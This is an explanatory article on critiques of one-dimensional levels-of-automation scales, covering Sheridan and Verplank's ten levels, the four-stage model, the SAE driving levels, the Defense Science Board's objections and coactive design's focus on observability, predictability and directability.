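# Critiques of one-dimensional levels-of-automation scales

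## The Sheridan, Parasuraman and SAE scales

A level of automation is a position on a ranked scale. At the bottom, a person does the whole task by hand, at the top a machine does it alone, and each position in between stands for some division of the work. Engineers began ranking machines this way in the late 1970s, for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and have since done the same for aircraft, industrial plants, robots and cars. A carmaker that describes its motorway assistant as "Level 2" is using one of these scales.

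Assigning a system a single level of automation is attractive because every project that combines people and machines has to decide who does what, and a level seems to settle this. Critics reject the single ranking because, they argue, autonomy is not one quantity. Most of them first criticize the oldest scale, which is also the one engineers reprint most often.

### Ten levels for a single decision

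In the 1970s, undersea work was pushing human divers to their limits. Deeper dives required expensive support equipment, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying in alarming numbers. The alternative was the teleoperator, an unmanned vehicle with cameras and a mechanical arm that someone on the surface steers by remote control. But teleoperators were clumsy, and their operators had to cope with muddy water, delayed signals and a mechanical hand far less nimble than their own. A robot that could do the job unaided might have solved the problem, but nobody knew how to build one.

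Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page technical report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), looked for something in between. A computer would do some of the work under supervisory control. In this arrangement a person hands over a task, monitors the machine while it runs, and gives new instructions or takes back direct control when the need arises. That left open how much to hand over, and the ten levels were a map of the possible answers. In the wording that most authors now use, they run roughly like this:

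| Level | What happens at the decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts with no help from the computer. |
| 2 | The computer lays out all the options. |
| 3 | The computer cuts the options down to a short list. |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option. |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation once the person says yes. |
| 6 | The computer goes ahead after a limited time unless the person says no. |
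| 7 | The computer acts without waiting and always reports afterwards. |
| 8 | The computer acts and reports only when the person asks. |
| 9 | The computer acts and reports only if it judges that it should. |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts on its own and ignores the person. |

Suppose that an undersea vehicle has to close one of several valves. At levels 1 to 4 the operator chooses the valve and gives the order, with varying amounts of advice from the computer. At level 5 the computer recommends a valve and closes it if the operator approves. At level 6 it closes the valve unless the operator objects. From level 7 upwards the computer always chooses and acts, and the levels differ in how much it tells the operator, who has no role at level 10.

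This list is abridged. The 1978 table ran to three pages, as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), and its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", such as the choice about the valve. A mission contains many such steps, which can be at different levels. For instance, the machine must make a correction alone if it is needed sooner than a signal can travel to the surface and back, while the operator can still make slower decisions.

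The 1978 table also had two more columns beside the description of each level, one for the human's functions and one for the computer's. Sheridan and Verplank built both from a small set of elements: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the human about it. Arrows between the columns showed which function led to which.

Johnson and colleagues reprint one row, a version of level 6 to which they added the reporting step from level 8. In this version, the human requests options and the computer gets them. The human then asks for a selection, and the computer selects an action. Once the human approves it, the computer starts the action, and afterwards the human can ask what happened and get a report. At level 1, the human gets the options, selects an action and starts it without any such exchange. A footnote to the original table allowed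 for other variations.

The version that became standard, published in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), omits the columns and arrows. It is a short list of descriptions, with the computer as the grammatical subject of every line. Some of the content also changed. At level 6, for example, the human in the 1978 wording hears of the computer's choice "in plenty of time" to stop it, whereas in the 2000 list the human has a restricted time to veto it.

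### Four stages of automation

The 2000 paper by Parasuraman and colleagues is better known for its second idea, that machines can take over different parts of a person's thinking. They divided automation into four stages, based on a simple model of how people process information.

The first stage is acquiring information, as when a radar turns to follow a target it has detected. The second is analysis, which means drawing inferences from the data, such as predicting where a reading in a chemical plant is heading. The third is choosing an action. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in the textbook chapter *Automation*, distinguish this stage from analysis because it involves costs and values: a system that recommends an action has to assume which outcomes are worse than others, whether or not its designers stated that assumption. The fourth stage is carrying out the action.

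The ten levels describe a choice among options, so they fit the third stage most directly. Hornbæk and colleagues give the example of a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. If the system recommends a manoeuvre that the pilot can ignore, it is at level 4. If it can take control when the pilot doesn't act, it is somewhere between levels 5 and 8, depending on how long it waits and what information it gives the pilot. Parasuraman and colleagues extended levels to the other stages, so a system has four levels, one for each stage, instead of a single level.

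In intensive care, for example, a bedside monitor continuously measures a patient's heart rate and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a reading is abnormal (acquisition, about level 7). Software combines the readings with laboratory results and offers the doctor three likely diagnoses (analysis, level 3). The doctor then chooses a treatment without help (choice, level 1). An infusion pump calculates the flow rate and starts delivering the drug once a nurse confirms it (action, level 5). These levels are rough because the list was worded for decisions, but they show why a single figure for the hospital's automation would leave a lot out. The levels can also vary independently. In another ward, the doctor might make the diagnosis unaided and enter it into a program that selects the treatment.

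Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to use the model to decide what to automate and how far. They were cautious because automation changes what people do as well as relieving them of work. A designer therefore picks a candidate level for each stage and judges it first by its likely effect on human performance, then by its reliability and how serious a wrong decision or bad outcome would be.

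Automation's effect on situation awareness comes up throughout the literature. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A pilot with good situation awareness knows the aircraft's altitude, realises that it is too low for the hills ahead, and knows how much time is left to climb. An autopilot that holds the altitude gives the pilot less reason to keep checking it. The pilot may then have more attention for other work but a weaker grasp of the flight.

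### Six levels for driving

The scale the public is most likely to know is the one for cars. SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for the vehicle industry, first issued it in January 2014. The April 2021 version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. It covers the driving task, which is much larger than a single decision. The task consists of steering, braking and accelerating, and watching the road and responding to what happens there. The levels divide it roughly as follows.

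| SAE level | Who steers and brakes | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Does not arise: the driver is driving |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Driver and system (it handles either steering or speed) | Driver | Driver |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | A person in the car, when the system asks |
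| 4, High Driving Automation | System, under set conditions | System | System |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System, wherever a human could drive | System | System |

The largest change for the driver comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the car may steer and brake for an hour without help, but the driver still has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 the driver can stop watching but must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the driver no longer has to be ready, because the system must bring the car to safety by itself.

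An SAE level applies to the feature in use, so a single car can operate at several levels. If a driver switches on a Level 2 assistant on the motorway and switches it off at the exit, the car goes from Level 0 to Level 2 and back. SAE counts only features that do part of the driving for a sustained period, so automatic emergency braking, which acts only briefly, does not raise the level.

### Why the scales spread

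Before there were levels-of-automation scales, designers used lists to divide work between people and machines. In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council, preparing for a national air traffic control system, drew up a table of what each does better. It listed speed, power and repetition as strengths of machines, and judgment and noticing patterns as strengths of people. Engineers call this table the Fitts list. A designer using it gives each task to whichever is better at it, so the task tends to go entirely to the human or entirely to the machine. Endsley and Kaber describe this as the traditional approach in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999).

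Levels described the designs between manual control and full automation, and they also suited the people who had to use them. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) draws on more than a decade of teaching engineers and computer scientists, most of whom had little or no training in how people interact with complex systems. They wanted clear, preferably numerical criteria, and many saw the human operator as a disturbance to design out. The levels helped them picture the range of possible designs, including those that kept a person involved, and gave them words for arguing about rival ones. Cummings adds that nobody meant the levels as rigid design criteria.

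A list short enough to fit on a slide also spreads easily. *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, includes an exhibit of levels of automation from high to low, and Hornbæk and colleagues were still teaching the ten levels and four stages to students of human-computer interaction in 2025. The list's popularity surprised Sheridan, whom Johnson and colleagues quote as saying that people had taken the published descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

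The SAE levels have a more modest purpose than the 2000 model. They let engineers and others describe driving features in consistent terms, but include no advice on which level a manufacturer should build.

### Levels as a means of control

A designer who picks a level of automation fixes the division of work in advance. Engineers soon wanted machines whose share of the work could change as conditions changed. Adjustable autonomy is any arrangement in which the division of work or authority between human and machine can change during operation. Near-synonyms in the literature include sliding autonomy, flexible autonomy and dynamic task allocation.

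The main forms differ in who starts the change. In adaptable automation, the human does. In the late 1970s, a student at Sheridan's laboratory was building an early example, a manipulator system called SUPERMAN. Its operator could teach the arm to unscrew a nut and drop it in a box, start the routine with one button, and take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick. In adaptive automation, the system starts the change. For example, the F-16 fighter has a device that detects when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It warns the pilot, and if the pilot does not respond, it levels the wings and recovers the aircraft. In mixed-initiative systems, either party can start the change.

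Adaptive automation needs a way to decide when to switch. In the F-16, the decision depends on the aircraft's path. It can also depend on the operator's condition, which is why *Human automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) covers the origins of adaptive automation and the methods for classifying an operator's functional state in one history. These methods use measurements to try to tell, for example, whether a person is overloaded, so that the machine can take on more of the work.

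Being able to change the division of work between human and machine does not guarantee that anyone is properly in charge. That further requirement is called meaningful human control, a term from the debate over autonomous weapons. To meet it, a system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its actions must be traceable to a person who understands it. A weapon that kept firing at soldiers who had surrendered would fail the first condition, and one whose operator had no idea how it picked its targets would fail the second.

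A level seems a natural way to set how much control the human keeps, because the scale is already ordered that way and lowering the number should give some control back. Levels 5 and 6 correspond to the familiar safeguards of consent and veto. A regulator can write a level into a rule, an inspector can check it, and an operator can change it with a switch. Endsley and Kaber explain that researchers had come to see intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved in the work, with better situation awareness and fewer of the problems people have when they are out of the loop. On this reasoning, a hospital worried about its infusion pumps could forbid any setting above level 5, and an operator who was losing track of a machine could lower its level.

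## The argument that autonomy is not one quantity

People use "autonomous" to describe both how free a machine is to act and how capable it is, so a level of autonomy might measure either. Setting a machine to a lower level gives a person more control only if the level measures how free the machine is to act.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, distinguish two meanings of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to do a task without help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control while it does the task. An elderly man who lives alone and copes well is self-sufficient. An autonomous region is self-directed because it runs its own affairs, even if it needs money from the capital to pay for them.

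Specialists also mix the meanings of autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues point to a 2002 book on software agents in which one chapter defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent is independent of its surroundings or its group. Another chapter replaces relative definitions with a test of whether the agent generates its own goals. Engineers who followed different chapters could reasonably disagree about how autonomous the same robot is.

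### Ability and permission

Bradshaw and colleagues plot the two qualities against each other and mark a typical problem in each corner of the diagram.

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust | Poor understanding |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden | Under-reliance |

The undersea vehicle that has to close a valve illustrates all four cases. If it can't find the valve and has no authority to close it, the operator does everything and the machine is a burden. If it often mistakes one valve for another but closes valves without asking, its owners trust it too much. If it reliably finds the right valve but has to wait for approval every time, they rely on it too little. If it is good at the job and free to do it, the crew may still be unable to tell what it is doing or what it will do next. Woods, one of the article's four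 authors, calls this "strong silent automation".

The article's example of under-reliance is the early Mars rovers, which could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. Because a mistake could be very costly and NASA did not fully trust the rovers' more advanced capabilities, a sizeable team of engineers directed them in detail. The rovers' level of automation was high if it refers to what they could do, but low if it refers to what NASA allowed. The difference matters when trying to give the rovers more autonomy, because better software would not have helped if the obstacle was permission.

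The rover example shows that what a machine is able to do can differ from what it is permitted to do, which is enough to support the argument. The article does not estimate what more freedom would have gained or how often the rovers would have gone wrong, so it leaves open whether NASA relied on them too little. A cautious policy may well have been right for a machine that nobody can reach to repair.

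Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels combine a machine's capability with its freedom to act, so a step up the scale can mean an increase in either. From level 2 to level 4 the computer must be more capable, since recommending one option takes more skill than listing them all. From level 5 to level 7 the same software could run unchanged, with less and less need for the operator's approval.

Bradshaw and colleagues advise designers to raise self-sufficiency and self-directedness together, along the diagonal from burden to the top right corner. A single number would be a fair summary of machines that stay on that diagonal, because a machine with more of one quality would also have more of the other. But the number would not show over-trust or under-reliance, which are the cases where somebody needs to act. It also would not show the problem in the top right corner, which depends on whether people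 can see, predict and redirect what the machine does.

Two dimensions are not enough either, and the article claims only that designers need "at least" these two. Self-sufficiency always depends on the task and the setting. A home thermostat works well by itself in a living room but would be useless as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. A rover might be good at driving round rocks but poor at choosing which ones to study, so it would need two points on the diagram. A single point would hide that difference, so the diagram has the same fault as the single scale, though in a milder form.

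### The Defense Science Board's advice

The immediate reason for the 2013 article was a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. In 2010 the department had asked the board how it could use autonomy more quickly and boldly. The board's task force found that the armed services, and even groups within one service, were spending heavily on defining autonomy and planning how to move up the levels. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), recommended that the department "abandon the debate over definitions of levels of autonomy".

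The people who gave this advice thought that the military was neglecting proven capabilities, such as automatic take-off and landing. They thought talk of levels contributed to this neglect by encouraging commanders to picture an uncontrolled machine at the top of the scale.

The Board's main complaint was that levels draw attention to the computer and away from the work that people and computers do together. If a service plans to have a level 6 vehicle within five years, its engineers will build the functions level 6 requires, but they may neglect the displays that let an operator check that the vehicle is still following the mission's priorities. The Board called the resulting designs brittle because they worked in the expected conditions but needed extra staff in any others.

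A drone can also be at several levels of automation at once, because several of a mission's functions run at the same time. It may hold its course unaided while a person points its camera and an analyst and a program share the work of interpreting the images. The mix of levels changes again when the drone comes in to land.

The Board put part of the blame on planners, who it said had taken Sheridan's levels from popular versions and misread each level as harder to achieve than the last. But moving from level 6 to level 7 may only require an engineer to remove the operator's veto, while moving from level 3 to level 4 could take years of research into how to pick the best option.

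On the same page as its criticism, however, the Board describes autonomy as a continuum, which is also one-dimensional, running from human control of every decision to the delegation of many functions. The Board objects only to giving a whole vehicle one position on that continuum for a whole mission.

Instead of using levels, the Board proposed looking at each design in three ways. Designers should consider whom the automation helps, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander, and how the division of work changes between the start, middle and end of a mission. They should also consider five trade-offs, such as the one between performing best in expected conditions and coping with surprises. The Board illustrated this trade-off with unmanned aircraft. Planners had expected 20 continuous patrols, but commanders came to demand 85. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a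 single patrol, and a budget officer could not learn about this staffing from a level assigned to the aircraft.

The Board's three-part framework had some effect on official language. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), which presented the Pentagon's plans for autonomy research to industry, used it as a starting point. However, the agreement between the Board and the 2013 article is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Woods sat on the task force and also co-wrote the article.

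### Seven objections to levels

Bradshaw and colleagues quote the Board and also list seven reasons why levels are a poor basis for planning autonomous systems. The reasons differ a good deal in strength, and some repeat others.

One of the better critiques of one-dimensional scales is that a single level treats different kinds of work as if they were the same. Choosing a valve, closing it and keeping the crew informed are different jobs, and a machine may be good at one and bad at another. The four-stage model of automation partly meets this objection because it separates analysis, choice and action, but it has no place for teamwork, such as warning a colleague about a change of plan.

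The objection that autonomy depends on context is also sound, but it applies to any performance measure that omits the conditions. An engineer can answer it by stating those conditions. The SAE scale does this at Level 4, where the system drives itself only under specified conditions.

Bradshaw and colleagues also object that levels encourage simplistic thinking, for example by making people see simultaneous activities as sequential. This restates the Board's point about simultaneous functions as a claim about psychology. They then take up the Board's objection that levels are insufficient for present and future challenges, using the example of teamwork, where members support each other's work as well as dividing it up. The example adds a reason to the complaint about different kinds of work, but the strength of that reason depends on how much joint work there is at each level, which the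 next section discusses.

Another objection is that levels are not "human-centered", because designers still have to be told separately to make systems usable and understandable. Levels also give too little guidance to anyone who has to turn a study of human work into software. Both objections are true, but they only apply to the view that choosing a level finishes the design. A level can be useful to designers even though it leaves these other questions open.

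The remaining objection is that levels are "not consistently ordinal", meaning that it isn't always clear which of two systems belongs higher on the scale. This is the most serious of the seven objections because a scale must be able to put systems in order, even if it is incomplete. It can also be tested with simple arithmetic.

### How many pairs a ranking can order

The four-stage model gives each system a profile of four levels, one each for acquisition, analysis, choice and action. The intensive care ward described earlier has the profile (7, 3, 1, 5). A second ward, where the program helps with treatment but not diagnosis, might have the profile (7, 1, 4, 5). The first ward has more automation of analysis and the second has more automation of choice, so the profiles alone don't determine which has more automation overall.

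Without further assumptions, the only safe rule is that one system has more automation than another if its level is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. In symbols, profile *a* ranks above profile *b* if *aᵢ* ≥ *bᵢ* for all four stages and *aᵢ* > *bᵢ* for at least one. Neither ward ranks above the other under this rule, so we cannot say which has more automation.

The following calculation, which does not come from the critics, illustrates the size of the problem they describe. With only three levels per stage (low, medium and high), four stages allow 3⁴ = 81 profiles, which form 81 × 80 / 2 = 3,240 pairs. The rule can order a pair only if one profile is at least as high as the other at every stage. At a single stage, two systems can be assigned levels in six ways that make the second at least as high as the first, three with equal levels and three with the second higher.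 Over four stages this makes 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. Removing the 81 in which the profiles are identical leaves 1,215 pairs that the rule can order, or 37.5 percent of all pairs.

| Stages | Levels per stage | Profiles | Pairs | Pairs the rule can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 (100%) |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 36 | 27 (75%) |
| 4 | 3 | 81 | 3,240 | 1,215 (37.5%) |
| 4 | 10 | 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 9,140,625 (18%) |

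The rule can order a smaller share of pairs as designers add levels. With very many levels, ties are rare, and one system ranks above the other only if it scores higher at all four stages. If each stage is equally likely to favour either system, independently of the other stages, all four will favour the same system one time in eight, so the share falls towards 12.5 percent.

These percentages treat every profile as equally common. Real systems vary less, since a machine that carries out an action has usually automated some of the earlier stages too. The rule could therefore probably order a larger share of real products, but this table doesn't show how large.

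Averaging the four levels would make any pair comparable, but it requires two assumptions that the scale doesn't support. One is that a level of analysis counts exactly as much as a level of choice, and the other is that the distance from level 1 to level 2 equals the distance from level 6 to level 7. The first ward averages 4 and the second 4.25, and a hospital that cared more about diagnosis could reverse that order by choosing different weights.

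### Counting later stages as more

Researchers who want to combine experiments on different machines need a ranking that can compare more pairs of systems. Wickens and others use one called degree of automation, which rests on three postulates. The first is that a higher level within a stage counts as more automation. The second is that automating a later stage also counts as more, other things being equal. The third, which follows from the first two, is that a system with higher levels at later stages, or at more of them, has more automation.

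The second postulate is the one that lets a researcher say that a machine which chooses an action has more automation than one which only analyses data at a similar level. In the example, it ranks the second ward above the first, because the second ward's automation is at a later stage and a higher level.

One way to make the postulate exact is to count a system as more automated if two of its stages swap levels and the later stage gets the higher one. With three levels per stage, this rule and the original one together order 2,226 of the 3,240 pairs, or 69 percent. The improvement is large, but it depends on a convention about what "more automation" means. Someone who thinks a computer's diagnosis shapes treatment more than its recommendation does could reasonably reject that convention.

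Even someone who accepts all three postulates can't rank every pair of systems. Suppose a third ward's program only lists all the possible treatments, which gives it a profile of (7, 1, 2, 5). Compared with the first ward's program, it has automation at a later stage but at a lower level. The researchers who proposed the postulates give this situation as the last of their four examples and concede that they can't rank it. To do so, they would have to measure stages and levels in common units, which they doubt is possible. This didn't affect their own work because none of the experiments they combined included such a pair, but a regulator comparing systems submitted by manufacturers could encounter one.

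### The defence of levels in 2018

Defenders and critics of levels debated them in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. The issue opened with a position paper by Kaber, who had worked on levels with Endsley in the 1990s, and commentaries from other specialists followed. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists several criticisms that the position paper acknowledged, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome.

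Kaber's remedy was to describe each level in more detail, so that a designer could look up what it leaves the human to do and how it affects workload and situation awareness, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong. Kaber tried this on the SAE scale and assigned the human more to do at Level 3 than SAE does, particularly in navigating, watching the surroundings and monitoring the system.

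In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) report that Kaber defended keeping levels because they are "handy" and because they are the best thing researchers can currently offer designers, who should not discard them before a replacement exists. Jamieson and Skraaning reject both reasons. They doubt that a model that predicts poorly can be handy, an objection that depends on the experimental evidence, and they argue that waiting for a replacement slows the search for one.

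They are right about the second reason if levels are a theory of how people respond to automation, because the lack of a rival does not make a theory true. If levels are a vocabulary, though, the lack of a rival is a reason to keep them. Engineers need some way to distinguish a machine that acts only with a person's consent from one that acts unless a person vetoes it, and they would be worse off if they dropped the words before finding better ones.

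Sheridan's defence was that the levels were never meant for the use critics were attacking. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, quote a 2018 statement by Sheridan that the levels were not "a prescription for designing automation". In the special issue, Sheridan doubted that dividing work between people and machines could become a science, and expected the design of large systems to remain mostly "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

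This answers the Board's complaint about development plans and the objection that levels give designers too little guidance. It fits the 1978 list better than the 2000 model, which Sheridan co-wrote as a guide for designers. It does not solve the ordering problem, because a list that only describes systems still implies that a system at level 7 is more automated than one at level 4. If the two systems differ at several stages, there may be no fact about which is more automated.

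Other defenders gave levels a smaller role. In the slides for Endsley's *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, the level is one design choice within a wider model of how people oversee autonomous systems, and designers set it separately for each function. On this view, a whole system has no single level, but the levels within each function are still ordered. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying some parts of the degree of automation model and elaborating others could address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

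According to the summary in Kaber (2019), *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Miller accepted that dividing a continuum into levels can isolate some of the ways in which features of automation affect human performance. But he said that levels omit details designers need, including how a person and a machine negotiate who will do what. For example, two systems at level 6 both act unless the operator objects. If one explains its plan and waits for a minute, while the other flashes a code on a crowded screen and waits for three seconds, only the first gives the operator a real chance to object.

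By 2019 Kaber recommended using levels mainly in the first stage of a project, when engineers are working out which divisions of labour are feasible. For later stages, Kaber recommended more detailed levels alongside other methods. This gives levels a much smaller role than specifying a finished system, and it is easier to defend.

Critics who want to replace the single scale disagree about what should replace it. Shneiderman (2020) also proposes two dimensions, but his are the level of automation and the level of human control, and he wants both to be high. In Bradshaw and colleagues' diagram, a capable machine under close human control falls in the corner for under-reliance. The two proposals are compatible only if "control" means that people can step in whenever they need to, not that they direct every move.

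Adding dimensions also has a drawback. Jamieson and Skraaning note that researchers could use a separate hierarchy for each stage or function of a system, and could let the levels change with circumstances. They warn that this tends to produce a separate description of every arrangement, with no general predictions to offer a designer. They also think the whole approach is too narrow. While working on highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many automated agents or with one that represents them all, and whether a single crew member should talk to an agent privately or the whole crew should hear. They found nothing useful on either question in the research on levels.

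## The interdependence argument and coactive design

A level of automation describes only how much of the work people and machines each do. The designers who had to decide whether an automated agent should communicate with one operator or a whole crew needed to know what people and machines require from each other. Johnson, Bradshaw and several of the other critics propose identifying these requirements first and using them to decide what to automate, an approach they call coactive design. Much of the work on it comes from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC).

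The approach builds on joint activity theory, which researchers developed from the linguist Herbert Clark's work on how people use language. In a joint activity, what each party does depends on what the other does, over a series of actions. Clark compares a musical solo with a duet. A pianist may play the same notes in both, but in the duet she must also listen to her partner, match the tempo and signal when to come in.

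The theory attributes successful teamwork to common ground, interpredictability and directability (*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, 2026). Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share. Interpredictability is their ability to anticipate each other, and directability is their ability to assess and adapt each other's actions as conditions change. People learn to establish common ground over a lifetime of dealing with other people. Because robots don't, designers have to build in the means to establish it, as the workshop paper *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity* points out.

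### Capacity, dependence and interdependence

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, begin with capacity, which is everything a person or machine needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills and resources. To fetch a can of soda, a robot has to know where the refrigerator is, get there without hitting anything, open the door, recognise the right can and have enough battery charge. If its owner wants the can within 30 seconds, it also has to be fast enough.

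A party is independent when it has every capacity that the activity requires in a given context, and dependent otherwise. A robot that is independent with a full battery can therefore become dependent when the battery is nearly empty.

Whereas dependence in this sense concerns one party and its task, Johnson and colleagues define interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage the dependencies in joint work. In their example of a train, the cargo car cannot move without the engine, and the engine cannot carry cargo without the car. They are interdependent only because they share the job of moving cargo. Without that job, the engine would not need the car.

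Some dependencies are hard, meaning that the work cannot be done unless the parties meet them, while others are soft, meaning that they are opportunities to do the work better. If a robot cannot open the refrigerator, it has a hard dependency on someone who can. If it can open the door but a person tells it which shelf the soda is on, the help is soft, because the robot would have found the can eventually. Johnson and colleagues' examples of soft help include "I'm running late" and "It has started to rain". They suggest that handling soft dependencies well often distinguishes great teams from good ones, but they base this on their own observations and offer no measurements.

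Meeting one dependency can create another. A blind person may get a guide dog to see the way ahead, but then needs a way to control where the dog goes. Meeting that need might create a third, so a designer who adds a helpful machine has to keep asking what new needs it creates.

### The substitution myth

Automating one part of a job changes the work that remains. The simplest reason, given in *Detecting Occurrences of the "Substitution Myth"*, is that somebody now has to make sure the machine is working properly. Engineers often assume that a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. Researchers call this assumption the substitution myth, and Johnson and colleagues take the idea from Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*.

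Automation can also remove work that nobody meant to remove. In 2013 an IHMC team took part in a simulated contest in which a remote operator had to make a humanoid robot pick up a hose. The team recorded the actions from one successful attempt and had the robot replay them as a script. When operators controlled the grasp themselves, they could check along the way that the hand had closed on the hose. The robot could not check its own grasp, and the script gave the operator no chance to do so.

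After many failures, the engineers let the operator step through the script one action at a time and added a display of what the robot would do next. The operator could now catch a bad grasp, but could only respond by aborting and writing a new script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. On a levels-of-automation scale, the first design would count as the most automated of the three. The later two restored the operator's ability to check and correct the robot's actions.

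Christoffersen and Woods argue that investigators tend to blame human error when people and machines perform badly together, yet many human-machine systems work adequately only because resourceful people compensate for machines that communicate poorly. If they are right, a good operating record does not show that the automation is good, since the operators may be making up for its faults.

Automation can be worthwhile even though it creates new work, which the substitution myth overlooks. Someone has to load a washing machine and notice when it leaks, but this takes far less effort than washing clothes by hand. A designer has to count the new work along with the work saved, and a level of automation does not include the new work.

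### Observability, predictability and directability

Johnson and colleagues identify three requirements for parties to understand and influence each other as they work together. Observability means that others can see the relevant parts of a party's state and of its knowledge of the task and surroundings. Predictability means that they can anticipate its actions well enough to rely on them when planning their own. Directability means that they can influence what it does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a timely warning.

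Christoffersen and Woods had named only two requirements, observability and directability, and their idea of observability included seeing what the machine would do next. Separating predictability from observability is useful because a machine can have one without the other. A display may show a vehicle's exact position and speed without indicating that it is about to turn.

All three requirements apply in both directions. For instance, a robot may need to detect whether its operator is paying attention, and the operator may need a prompt from the robot to look at something.

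Johnson and colleagues find the same three problems in a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, in which a science team worked with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to work out what had gone wrong. They did not understand why it made certain decisions. Only the robot could perform some actions, so the scientists had no authority over those actions.

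More of each quality is not always better. An operator who receives every sensor reading may miss the one that matters, and constant opportunities to intervene can become interruptions. Johnson and colleagues therefore want designers to provide enough of each quality to support the relationships they have chosen. The survey *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019) treats how much is enough for a given task as an open research question. It describes directability as a range from occasional, coarse control to continuous, fine control.

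### What an operator needs at levels 4 to 8

The operator gradually loses control of the decision from level 4 to level 8 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The table below lists what the operator of the undersea vehicle would need at each of these levels when the computer deals with a valve. It extends Johnson and colleagues' 2011 analysis of level 6.

| Level | What the operator must see | What the operator must anticipate | What the operator must be able to change |
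|---|---|---|---|
| 4: the computer recommends | The recommended valve, the reasons for it and the alternatives | When the advice is likely to be wrong | The choice of valve, and the preferences behind the advice |
| 5: it acts with approval | The exact action awaiting approval, and how confident the computer is | What will happen after approval | The proposal, as well as whether it goes ahead |
| 6: it acts unless vetoed | The pending action and the time left | When the computer will act, and with what effect | The action, before time runs out |
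| 7: it acts and then reports | What the computer did and how the valve responded | Which conditions will make the computer act | The result, if it is reversible, and the limits on future actions |
| 8: it reports if asked | The same information as at level 7, on request | When something may have happened that is worth asking about | The same things as at level 7, and what a report covers |

At level 4 the operator decides, but may depend heavily on how the computer has narrowed the options. If the computer has wrongly ruled out the best valve and the operator has no other source of information, the operator cannot correct the mistake. Johnson and colleagues use this problem to question whether compiling the options is a lesser form of autonomy than choosing among them.

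At level 5, the operator's approval means little unless the operator has some idea why the computer chose this valve. Johnson and colleagues (2011) list the computer's reasoning and confidence level among the things a human needs before approving. The computer also depends on the human for preferences, constraints and approval, and to decide what it should report, when and to whom.

Level 6 gives the operator time to stop the computer, so the operator has to follow what the computer is doing as it prepares to act. Yet the original 1978 table does not list stopping among the human's functions. Johnson and colleagues think this omission may come from treating the work as a sequence in which the human and the computer take turns.

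By level 7 the operator can no longer prevent a particular action, so predicting it matters more. An operator who knows that the computer closes a valve whenever pressure passes a certain limit can keep a diver away from the valve. At level 8 the operator also has to know when to ask. A change in the vehicle's behaviour might prompt the operator to do so, but a silent fault might give no clue that anything is wrong.

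A change of level can also have side effects that are not in its description. Johnson and colleagues consider a computer that used to list the options and wait for a request before selecting one, but now selects one immediately. The human can no longer see the options or decide when the selection starts. A designer who knows this might keep the faster selection and display the options anyway.

### The hard cases at levels 1 and 10

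*Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity* describes all the drones, cars and surgical machines that people call autonomous as interdependent with people. This claim fits the middle of the ten-level scale well, but is harder to apply at the ends.

At level 1 the computer gives no help, so the operator's decision does not depend on it. The undersea operator still needs the vehicle's cameras and arm, but those belong to the wider task of working underwater. A diver who chooses a valve and closes it by hand does not depend on a machine for either step.

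At level 10 the computer decides, acts and ignores the person. Somebody still chose the mission, maintains the vehicle and lives with the results, but these facts concern the whole operation rather than a single decision. Johnson and colleagues themselves point out that a machine's autonomy depends on the size of the task being considered. Their example is the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars. Some entrants failed as autonomous racers because they could follow a road but could not handle traffic. They would have counted as fully autonomous if the task had been to follow an empty road. By the same reasoning, a computer can be fully independent in closing a valve while the crew and the vehicle remain interdependent in carrying out the mission.

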